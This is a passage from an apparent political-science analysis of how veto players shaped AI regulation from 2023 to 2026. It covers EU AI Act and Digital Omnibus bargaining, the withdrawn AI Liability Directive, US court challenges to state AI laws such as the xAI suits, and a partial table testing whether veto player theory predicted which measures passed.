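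In January the Belgian presidency sent governments the final text of the AI Act, and several asked for clarification. Mangin reports in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that France and Germany wanted to revisit the rules on general-purpose AI, while some governments wanted a smaller role for the AI Office. France and Germany also tried to assemble a blocking minority, according to *Council to vote on EU AI Act* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

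Austria also had serious objections, but it wanted stronger protections. It considered the exceptions for live biometric identification too broad and wanted to ban emotion recognition outright. Austria and France could block the text together only if each preferred no Act to this one. A government that wanted stronger protections had little reason to reject the Act and be left with none, unless it expected a better text soon.

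Delay would have been riskier than usual that winter because Parliament and the Council had to adopt the Act before the European elections in June. Bird & Bird put the latest date for a final draft in early February, and a long enough delay might have pushed the decision into the next Parliament. France, Germany and Italy had a large enough combined population to use the postponement rule, but they do not seem to have done so.

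The possible blocking minority collapsed when Wissing's party, the liberal FDP, dropped its objections to the Act. The FDP was the smallest member of Germany's governing coalition and had argued for lighter rules. German governments usually abstain in the Council when coalition partners disagree, so the party alone could have kept Germany from voting for the Act. On January 30, Wissing announced that Germany would support it. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* reported that this made a block much less likely.

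France and Italy together held 28.4 percent of the EU's population. Without Germany, they would have needed at least two more governments, representing more than 6.6 percent between them, to form a blocking minority.

On February 2, 2024, the ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the text, and Germany's economics ministry stressed that the approval was unanimous (BMWK, 2024). The unanimity is weak evidence of agreement, because once France could not block the Act, voting no would have gained it nothing. The US Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws was weak evidence of agreement for the same reason.

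### What France gained by holding out

Two days before the vote, *IA Act* (Szczepanski, 2024) described France as isolated and reduced to seeking an interpretative statement from the Commission. But French officials said that France had become favorable "because we have been heard", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, which lists regular updates of the computing threshold and a mention of business secrecy in one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but do not impose duties.

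Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) states more bluntly that France backed down on both of its remaining complaints, which were that the threshold for systemic-risk models was too low and the duty to summarize training data too broad. The final text kept both provisions, and Agence Europe's source confirmed that the definition of systemic-risk models had not changed. Open Future seems to be right about the wording of the law.

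France did win promises about how the Commission would apply the Act. In a declaration at the February meeting, the Commission promised expert groups, consultations, a template for the training-data summary that would protect trade secrets, and updates to the criteria for classifying models. France thought these promises important enough to list in a formal statement when the Council adopted the Act in May (Council of the European Union, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

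These promises could matter a good deal. The Commission can change the computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's legislature, by contrast, has to pass a new law to change the threshold in SB 53. A government that lost the argument over 10²⁵ operations in the trilogue could therefore try again with the Commission, without assembling a qualified majority for a new law. ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024) observed that France had postponed its doubts to the implementation phase more than abandoned them.

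### The Digital Omnibus and the August deadline

The AI Act took effect in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose staff or assess credit, were due to start on August 2, 2026. These rules mainly concern how companies build and use AI for particular purposes, so they are not frontier-AI measures. But the dispute over their start date clearly shows how a deadline can change the status quo.

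On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would postpone these duties. If Parliament and the Council failed to agree in time, the duties would apply as written, so anyone who preferred the existing AI Act could get their way by refusing a deal. In 2023, refusal had favored opponents of the Act, because without a deal there would have been no Act.

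| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| March 26, 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments |
| Late April | An expected agreement slips |
| May 8 | Negotiators have a draft agreement |
| June 16 | Parliament approves the agreed text |
| June 29 | The Council approves it |
| July 27 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| August 2 | High-risk duties would have started |

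The law took effect only six days before the deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* calls this the very last minute.

The Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into products, originally due to apply from August 2027, will now apply from August 2, 2028. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when technical standards and other guidance were ready, with these dates as the latest possible. Fixing the dates removed the Commission's discretion over timing and gave companies a firmer basis for planning.

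Several other changes came with the delay:

- The law now prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
- Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps, have simpler paperwork.
- Companies have a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias in AI systems, and the AI Office has a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.
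- Machinery moves out of the full high-risk regime of the AI Act and into its own safety law.

The change to machinery law shows that the bargaining covered more than dates. A dispute over Annex I, the AI Act's list of products that EU safety laws already cover, delayed the deal in April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists two laws to amend, the AI Act and a regulation on aviation safety. The title of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds the machinery regulation.

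Makers of machinery were not fully exempted. The Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and under recital 42 of the Omnibus they should apply by August 2, 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The change gave manufacturers one set of rules to follow and let supporters of the AI Act keep the substance of the requirements.

When legal duties are about to start, the two sides in a negotiation can trade a delay for something else. Suppose one side gains 4 points from a delay and loses 1 point from a new ban, while the other loses 2 points from the delay and gains 3 from the ban. The second side would refuse the delay by itself. If the law contains both, the first side comes out 3 points ahead and the second 1 point ahead, so both accept. If no duties were about to start, there would be nothing to delay, and the first side would refuse the ban.

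It is less clear that negotiators traded the bans for the delay. Few politicians would defend a tool for making images of child abuse, so the bans might have passed on their own merits once there was a law to add them to. The August deadline made the Omnibus much like a must-pass bill in Congress, and legislators tend to add popular measures to such bills. A stronger AI Office also suited people on both sides, since one central authority can be tougher than 27 national ones and simpler for companies to deal with.

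Even a supporter of strict rules might have preferred to delay the duties rather than impose them before companies knew how to comply. If so, nobody's first choice was the old start date, and Parliament and the Council could agree on a delay without trading concessions. Colorado's legislators had managed only to postpone their law in 2025, but the EU revised and postponed its law at the same time, despite starting less than nine months before the old start date.

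The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the Omnibus the first substantive amendment to the AI Act and warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. Under the Omnibus, the duties for stand-alone systems will begin in December 2027 unless Parliament and the Council agree otherwise, and anyone who wants a further delay will again have to persuade the Commission to propose one.

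### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission used its power to withdraw proposals to end a third AI measure, the AI Liability Directive. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI systems. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant met certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant rebutted this.

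The proposal was already milder than Parliament wanted. In a 2020 resolution that Voss drafted, Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong. The Commission's text, which Parliament had to start from, instead required claimants to prove fault, with some help.

Work on the AI liability directive stopped until the AI Act had passed, and the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. That September, a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the directive to general-purpose and other "high-impact" AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The change would have covered frontier developers and given Europe liability rules closer to those in California's SB 1047.

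Voss, now the rapporteur, published a timetable in January 2025 that would have ended with adoption in February 2026. He opened a six-week consultation on February 3. Eight days later, the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its annual work program, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). The Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement". The move was a surprise, and the directive was one of 37 proposals the Commission dropped at the same time, according to Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025).

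The announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's approach to AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) acknowledges that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but says the directive's prospects already looked poor before the speech. If the speech had an effect, it was because the Commission had the power to act on it.

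In withdrawing the directive, the Commission used a real veto only if a qualified majority in the Council was still possible. If governments with a blocking minority opposed the directive, it would have failed anyway. The Council had held only preliminary discussions, and Poland, which held the presidency, had shown interest in continuing. But members of Parliament's legal affairs committee disagreed in December 2024 about whether Europe needed common liability rules at all.

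Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. This opinion may not be strong evidence that the directive would have failed anyway, because it came three months after the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the directive. Some members may have seen no point in defending a proposal that the Commission had abandoned. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

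The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, but the revised Product Liability Directive, which it had proposed at the same time, became law. The revised directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. People harmed by AI for reasons other than a defective product still depend mainly on national law for compensation.

### Who wins in closed talks

Political scientists who compare opening positions with final texts have tended to find that the Council gets more of what it wants than Parliament does. Veto player theory suggests a reason. When a law would create new duties, some governments usually prefer something close to the status quo, so they can accept the law's failure more easily than Parliament's majority can. If there are enough of them to block the law, Parliament has to meet their terms.

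The AI Act partly fits this pattern. Before the Act, no EU law specifically banned live face recognition by police, so governments that wanted to keep the option had less to lose from a breakdown in negotiations, and they won broad exceptions. France, Germany and Italy could also have accepted having no rules for foundation models. They got much less because they lacked the fourth government needed for a blocking minority and the Commission's compromise kept binding rules.

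In the Omnibus talks, the advantage shifted towards whoever preferred the AI Act's original timetable. An analyst can therefore infer little about a particular law from the general finding that the Council wins more often, unless they also know what happens if the talks fail.

Trilogues are hard to study because they are held in private. In 2016 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on those institutions to publish more trilogue documents. Two years later an EU court ruled that Parliament could not, as a general rule, refuse to release negotiators' working tables while talks were under way. Critics argue that voters need such documents to hold their representatives responsible for concessions.

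Secrecy also makes it difficult to tell why a government opposed a law. Some German representatives suggested they might vote against the AI Act because it did not ban biometric surveillance. EDRi found no evidence that Germany had fought for such a ban in the negotiations, and it cited leaked documents suggesting that the real objection was to the rules on general-purpose models. EDRi was not a neutral source, since it wanted stricter rules itself, but nobody could check either account against an official record of the talks.

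Negotiators can reasonably argue that closed trilogues make compromise easier. A government that takes a firm position in public may find it harder to back down, whereas France could abandon its opposition to the AI Act and present the result as a success. If trilogues were public, some governments might stick to demands they would otherwise trade away, and fewer laws might pass.

Publishing the working tables would show what the Council refused, but not which governments made it refuse. The table for the Omnibus, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has one column each for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement. All 27 governments share the Council's column.

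## Courts that can suspend or strike down AI laws

A court can strike down a law after both chambers have passed it and the governor has signed it. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, eleven months after Governor Newsom signed them.

### When a court is a veto player

Tsebelis considers a court a veto player if it can interpret the constitution, because legislators cannot reverse its reading by amending an ordinary statute. When a court interprets a statute, it has no veto, since legislators who dislike the ruling can change the law. Judges can sometimes choose between these roles by resting a decision on either the constitution or a statute. Tsebelis warns that politicians might reconsider a court's powers if it relied on the constitution all the time.

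A court without a veto can still shape policy when the legislature and the governor cannot agree on how to correct its reading of a law. In the earlier invented example, the legislature's median member is at 6 on the strictness scale and the governor is at 1.5, so any reading of an unclear law between those points would stand.

Tsebelis illustrates this freedom with the US Supreme Court's rulings on school desegregation and privacy, which he attributes to the large number of American veto players. The examples fit poorly because those rulings interpreted the Constitution, so even a united Congress could not have reversed them with an ordinary law. He also cites better evidence, a study by Nicos Alivizatos that found that judges were most active in countries with many veto players.

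In his 2002 book, Tsebelis adds that other veto players usually absorb a constitutional court, meaning that the court does not make policy any harder to change. Politicians choose the judges, often by agreement between parties, so the judges' preferences tend to fall within the politicians' own range. This argument is much weaker for state AI laws, because the president and the US Senate choose federal judges and nobody in a state government such as California's has a vote.

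Unlike legislators, judges cannot act until somebody sues, and they must justify their decisions with a legal test, so they may uphold a law they consider foolish. But they can strike down one clause and keep the rest, whereas a president has to accept or reject the whole bill.

A final ruling can take years, so companies usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case continues. The company must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. It must also show that an injunction would be fair to both sides and serve the public interest.

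A ruling against state laws would change what Congress can agree on. In the earlier example, state laws had moved the status quo from 0 to 3, and the light-touch player, at 1, could not undo them without the consent of the strict player, at 6. If a court struck those laws down, the status quo would return to 0. The two players could then agree on a federal law, but only one below 2. The strict player would be at least a point worse off than before the ruling.

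### The lawsuits so far

No court has yet ruled on a legal duty to reduce or disclose catastrophic risks from AI. As of the start of December 2026, no developer appears to have challenged SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

| Case | State law | Court | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | California's AB 2655 and AB 2839, on election deepfakes | Federal district court, Eastern District of California | Judge struck down both laws, August 2025 |
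| *xAI v. Bonta* | California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Federal district court, then the Ninth Circuit appeals court | Judge refused to suspend the law, March 4, 2026; appeal heard November 18 |
| *xAI v. Weiser* | Colorado's SB 205, on AI in important decisions | Federal district court, Colorado | Court approved a delay in enforcement, April 27, 2026; the state replaced the law in May |
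| xAI's suit against Minnesota | Ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people | Federal district court | Judge considering an injunction, August 20, 2026 |

The California training-data case matters most for frontier developers because it concerns many of the same companies as SB 53, which also works mainly by making them publish information.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts use several tests for compelled disclosures, and the choice of test often decides the case.

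Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a state to pass. The state must have a compelling reason for the law and use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. Commercial speech, which is roughly speech connected with a sale, gets less protection. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Central Hudson* (1980), a law on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. *Zauderer* (1985) set an easier test for laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service. The requirement only has to be reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome.

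AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as who owns the data and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

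Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it, but he refused to suspend the law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). He considered the training data summaries commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, according to his reasoning, largely reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A customer might, for example, want to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data.

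Bernal was inclined to think the law would pass the *Zauderer* test. He used *Central Hudson* instead, because the Supreme Court has seldom applied *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. Under that stricter test, he found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown it was likely to win. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to customers or that the state demanded more than it needed.

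The company's other claims also failed. It argued that the law was too vague, but Bernal pointed to the list of topics and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its complaint. It also argued that the state was taking its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. Bernal found this claim too abstract because xAI first had to show that the information qualified as a trade secret.

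xAI, now called SpaceXAI, took the case to the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and eight other western states. California described the summaries as "classic commercial speech" in its brief, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the November hearing, the judges appeared skeptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. Questions at a hearing are an unreliable guide to the ruling.

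A broad decision for xAI could endanger SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California and its allies argue for a test even more lenient than Bernal's. One of the article's main sources, the lawyer Ben Rashkovich, works for a group that filed a brief against xAI, so he has reason to stress the danger. A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind the federal courts that would hear a challenge to SB 53. Courts in New York and Illinois are in other circuits and would not have to follow it, though judges there might find it persuasive.

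A recent climate case may be a better guide to how SB 53 would fare. Two California laws, SB 253 and SB 261, require large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and the financial risks they face from climate change. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on both by two votes to one. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) sets out the results:

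| What companies must disclose | Type of speech | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own emissions and those from the energy they buy | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | The requirement stays in force |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders | Not commercial | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks | Not commercial | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

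The risk reports failed because they required companies to make predictions and subjective, potentially ideological judgments. Under SB 53, safety incident reports are mostly factual, like emissions reports, and go to state officials instead of the public. But the law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of a new model's catastrophic risks, and those assessments involve predicting what people might do with the model.

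California could argue that SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe tests they have run and procedures they follow, which are facts about their own business. It is also easier to test whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon than to predict how climate change will affect a company's strategy. A challenger could reply that a catastrophe mainly threatens bystanders, so the disclosures are less relevant to a customer's choice of product than a summary of training data is. If a court then applied strict scrutiny, the state would at least have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths.

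The climate ruling may not last, because a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges or the Supreme Court could still take up the dispute. The dissenting judge, Bennett, would have blocked all of SB 253 because he did not think investors' interest in a disclosure was enough to make it commercial speech. His view would also weaken the defense of AB 2013, because that defense depends on customers' interest in training data.

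The bargaining that turned SB 1047 into SB 53 may have increased the risk of this kind of lawsuit. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, which is mainly a rule about conduct. SB 53 relies on making developers publish information, so a company can more easily challenge it as compelled speech. Rules about conduct might also be vulnerable under the First Amendment. In Colorado, xAI argued that the state was compelling speech by making the company change how it trained its Grok model and what the model produced. If courts accept that argument, a duty to prevent dangerous outputs could be open to the same challenge.

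### State laws that affect business elsewhere

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

The Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. The Court rejected that rule and let the ban stand.

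A law that favors local companies over outsiders is still almost always invalid. Other laws fail only if their burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive in relation to their local benefits. The justices disagreed in *Ross* about how judges should compare burdens and benefits, for instance when the burden is financial and the benefit is the humane treatment of animals.

SB 53 does not favor Californian developers, and many of the companies it covers are based in the state. Its disclosure duties place a fairly small burden on interstate trade, because a company can write one safety plan and publish it everywhere. Illinois and New York have adopted similar laws, which makes it harder to argue that developers face conflicting demands.

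A state's power to block models would be easier to challenge. A pork producer can keep some pigs in larger pens for the Californian market, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. If one large state required changes to a model before release, the developer would probably make them nationwide. However, the company could still withhold the model from that state, and under *Ross* heavy costs outside the state are not enough by themselves to invalidate a law.

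xAI used this ground against Colorado's law. It said the state was regulating work that took place entirely elsewhere, since xAI is a Nevada company with headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, according to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. No court ruled on the claim. Business groups made a similar one against California's climate laws, and the district court dismissed it early in the case, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* notes.

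### Preemption without a new federal law

Federal law overrides state law when Congress expressly forbids state rules, when it regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for them, or when a state rule conflicts with a federal one. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so anyone who wants a court to block SB 53 on these grounds has to find a conflict with an older federal statute.

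Lawsuits against AI laws sometimes succeed. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated content about elections. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled for the platforms that had challenged it, citing Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He struck down a second law, AB 2839, on First Amendment grounds because it restricted what people could say about candidates. The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody video of Kamala Harris that imitated her voice.

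Both rulings offer courts little guidance on safety plans. SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts about their own models, whereas Section 230 concerns content that other people supply and AB 2839 restricted political speech.

A federal agency can preempt state law through a regulation only if Congress gave it power over the subject. In an order that took effect in 2018, the Federal Communications Commission gave up most of its authority over internet providers and barred states from writing their own rules on net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all internet traffic alike. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the blanket ban on state rules because the agency could not preempt states in a field it had no power to regulate. An agency that declined to regulate frontier AI for lack of authority would face the same difficulty if it tried to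 stop states from regulating it.

An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so the December 2025 order seeks a legal basis in the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. It directed the agency to issue a policy statement explaining when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. Such a statement gives companies the agency's reading of the law but does not bind courts. Since 2024, federal judges have also had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

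Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, SB 53 would probably survive because it does not regulate the content of model outputs. The theory fits laws against discrimination by AI systems much better. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal of July 2026 named Colorado's law, although the state had already repealed it.

If Congress passes a preemption law, judges will have to decide which state laws it covers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, is unclear about whether it covers state laws already in force. Congress could amend the law if it disagreed with a court's interpretation, but veto players who preferred that interpretation could block the amendment.

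### The Justice Department's part

The Justice Department asked to join xAI's Colorado case on April 24, 2026. This appears to have been the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named. The department did not immediately tell Axios whether the case was part of its new AI task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

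Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the order had directed the task force to look for Commerce Clause violations and preemption. In Colorado, the Justice Department relied instead on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how AI systems affect racial groups or the sexes, but exempted some practices meant to increase diversity. That argument has no obvious use against a duty to report safety incidents or publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

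Three days later, the court approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. Weiser would not enforce the law until at least 14 days after the court ruled on an injunction, and xAI would wait to request one until the state had finished its rules or replaced the law. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) notes that both sides had requested the delay, so the order is not evidence about whether the law was constitutional.

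The agreement may have affected the legislature, which had about two weeks left in its session. Supporters of the original law had been able to refuse changes because its duties would begin on June 30 anyway. After April 27, refusing changes would have preserved duties that Weiser had promised not to enforce for some time, at least against xAI. A lawsuit can therefore weaken a law's supporters before any judge considers the merits. The agreement also left xAI free to challenge the replacement law.

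In Minnesota, the Justice Department supported xAI without becoming a party to the case. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in other people's lawsuits, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticizes the tools that the state banned but argues that the law is not narrowly tailored to them. If a court agreed, its ruling would depend on how Minnesota wrote this ban and would have little bearing on frontier AI laws.

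On October 13, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the task force created by the December order into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports. The new task force mainly coordinates action against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. Its duties still include the department's own civil lawsuits on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so it can keep suing states, but it now has to divide its attention between those suits and criminal cases.

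### Writing laws with lawsuits in mind

Legislators who expect a lawsuit can write a bill to limit the effect of losing. The simplest precaution is a severability clause, in which they state that the rest of the law should stand if a court strikes down one part. California's emissions law has such a clause, and after the Ninth Circuit objected to the rule on suppliers' and customers' emissions, it told the lower court to decide whether that rule could be separated from the others.

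Severability can leave a player worse off than if it had refused a compromise. In the earlier two-scale example, the strict player's ideal point was (6,1), and it accepted a package at (3,4), which raised both strictness and national uniformity from zero. Suppose a court strikes down the duties on developers but leaves the limits on state laws. Policy moves to (0,4), which is 6.71 from the strict player's ideal, while the old status quo was only 6.08 away.

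If a federal bill like the FRONTIER Act became law, a company could challenge its disclosure duties as compelled speech without challenging its limits on state laws. A court could then strike down the duties and leave the limits in place. Supporters of the duties could protect themselves with a clause that voids each part if a court strikes down the other. Supporters of the limits might object, because a successful lawsuit against the duties would then also end the national standard.

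Narrower disclosure requirements are also safer in court. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, which makes it harder to argue that the state is taking their property. Numerical thresholds, such as 10²⁶ computing operations, make a law harder to challenge as vague. AB 2013's list of twelve topics helped in the same way, though a longer list also gives a company more to call burdensome. After the climate ruling, a cautious sponsor would ask developers for their tests and results but not for their opinion of how likely a catastrophe is, though the public might then learn less about the most important risks.

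Sponsors also have to be careful how they explain a bill. In the California case, xAI used a supporter's remark about biased data as evidence of a political motive. The remark did no harm, but it might have if a legislator had made it or the bill had repeated it. In Colorado, xAI complained that lawmakers had included no findings to explain why the law was necessary. A sponsor who records expert evidence for each duty gives the state something to cite later.

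A delayed effective date gives judges time to rule before companies have to comply. It also makes a late request for emergency relief less convincing. xAI sued fifteen months after Newsom signed AB 2013. In Minnesota, the judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was urgent. But a delay also gives opponents time to return to the legislature, as they did in Colorado.

### The EU's Court of Justice

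The Court of Justice can annul an EU law that violates the EU's treaties or its Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it is a veto player by the same test. Governments and EU institutions have about two months after a law's publication to request annulment. A company can sue directly only under strict conditions, and it usually has to show that the law affects it individually. The deadline for challenging the AI Act directly expired in 2024, but a company can still dispute the Act's validity in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice.

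Frontier developers are more likely to reach the court by contesting a fine. The AI Act lets the judges cancel, reduce or increase a fine the Commission imposes on the developer of a general-purpose model. The judges may then have to decide what the Act's less precise terms, such as "systemic risk", mean.

How long a court's interpretation of a law stands depends on how easily lawmakers can override it. Tsebelis argues that the European Court of Justice could push European integration forward until the mid-1980s because laws needed every government's agreement, which made its decisions hard to reverse. A study he cites found that the judges became less active once the Council could decide by qualified majority. Lawmakers can now override an interpretation of the AI Act more easily than they could have under unanimity, provided the Commission proposes the change.

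## How well veto players predicted which measures passed, 2023–2026

A good test of veto player theory is if an analyst can use it to predict, before the decision, whether a bill will pass. Twelve AI measures from the United States, the European Union and Britain allow a rough test, but the method has known problems.

### Ganghof's three problems

Ganghof argues that any study of veto players has to identify the real ones, measure what they want, and decide whether players of different kinds have the same effect.

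Analysts misidentify veto players when they add or divide players to rescue the theory. Ganghof's example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of European pension reform. The British government looked powerful enough to ignore its opponents but still made significant concessions. Bonoli divided the British executive into separate players, which preserved the veto explanation. Ganghof suggests that ministers may simply have realized that their first plan would hurt the economy or lose them votes.

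Preferences are harder still to identify, because nobody can observe them directly. Analysts usually infer them from the same actions they are trying to explain. If the only evidence that Governor Newsom disliked SB 1047 is that he vetoed it, his dislike cannot explain the veto. Ganghof calls this "a permanent threat of circularity". *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change* (Tsebelis, König and Debus, 2010), a later review, also stresses the need to identify what veto players prefer.

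Ganghof doubts that Tsebelis's own test on European labor laws solved this problem. Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' ratings of how far left or right each party stood in general, and the ratings did not change over time. They may be a poor guide to what a party thought of a particular law on working hours. If the test had gone badly, Tsebelis could have blamed the ratings and kept the theory. The result also loses its statistical significance without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and Britain. Ganghof concludes that the theory may be better as a framework for building explanations than as a claim that data could refute.

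The last problem is equivalence. Some researchers add up veto points as if a country's seventh had the same effect as its first. But players differ in how much they gain from saying no. An opposition party may reject a bill it mildly likes, because voters would give the government the credit. Ganghof and Thomas Bräuninger describe this with a sacrifice ratio:

sacrifice ratio = |p − x| / |q − x|

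x is the player's ideal point, q is the status quo, and p is the policy furthest from x that the player will still accept. Suppose the status quo is at 0 and an opposition party's ideal point is at 5. With a ratio of 1, the party accepts anything between 0 and 10, as in the basic model. With a ratio of 0.6, it accepts only policies within three points of its ideal, from 2 to 8. It would refuse a bill at 1, even though it prefers that bill to the existing law. A small coalition party that badly wants to stay in government may have a ratio above 1 and accept bills it likes slightly less than the existing law. Senate Democrats may have had a low ratio when they blocked the data center bill a few weeks before the 2026 election.

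An analyst can partly avoid circularity by inferring a player's position only from what that player said or did before its decision, and by making no forecast if the player gave no clear sign. Statistical forecasters follow a similar rule. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, trained his models on earlier Congresses and then used them to predict whether bills in the next Congress would become law.

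However, knowledge of the outcome easily leaks into forecasts. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models analyze policy, gives them only a bill's title and has them forecast whether it will become law. Its creators also wrote summaries of the bills, but most of the summaries of US bills revealed the outcome. A governor's veto message also reveals the outcome, so it cannot be used as evidence for a forecast.

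Earlier statements are also imperfect evidence, because a governor may threaten a veto as a bluff or say nothing, which leaves the analyst with no position to record.

### Twelve measures

The table applies this rule to twelve measures. It includes the Digital Omnibus, which is not a frontier-AI measure, because it amended the law that contains the EU's rules on models. The position column covers only what was public before the decision, or before December 1, 2026, for measures unfinished by then.

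| Measure | Formal veto players | Votes needed | Most reluctant player's earlier position | If nothing passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's model rules | Parliament, Council | Majority; qualified majority | France, Germany and Italy wanted a code of conduct instead of binding duties | No EU duties on model developers | Passed, 2024 |
| EU Digital Omnibus | Parliament, Council | Majority; qualified majority | Parliament had amended the proposal, not rejected it | High-risk duties start in August 2026 | Passed, 2026 |
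| SB 1047, California | Assembly, Senate, governor | Simple majorities | Newsom had not said what he would do | No state safety duties | Vetoed, 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Assembly, Senate, governor | Simple majorities | Newsom had hinted at support | No state safety duties | Signed, 2025 |
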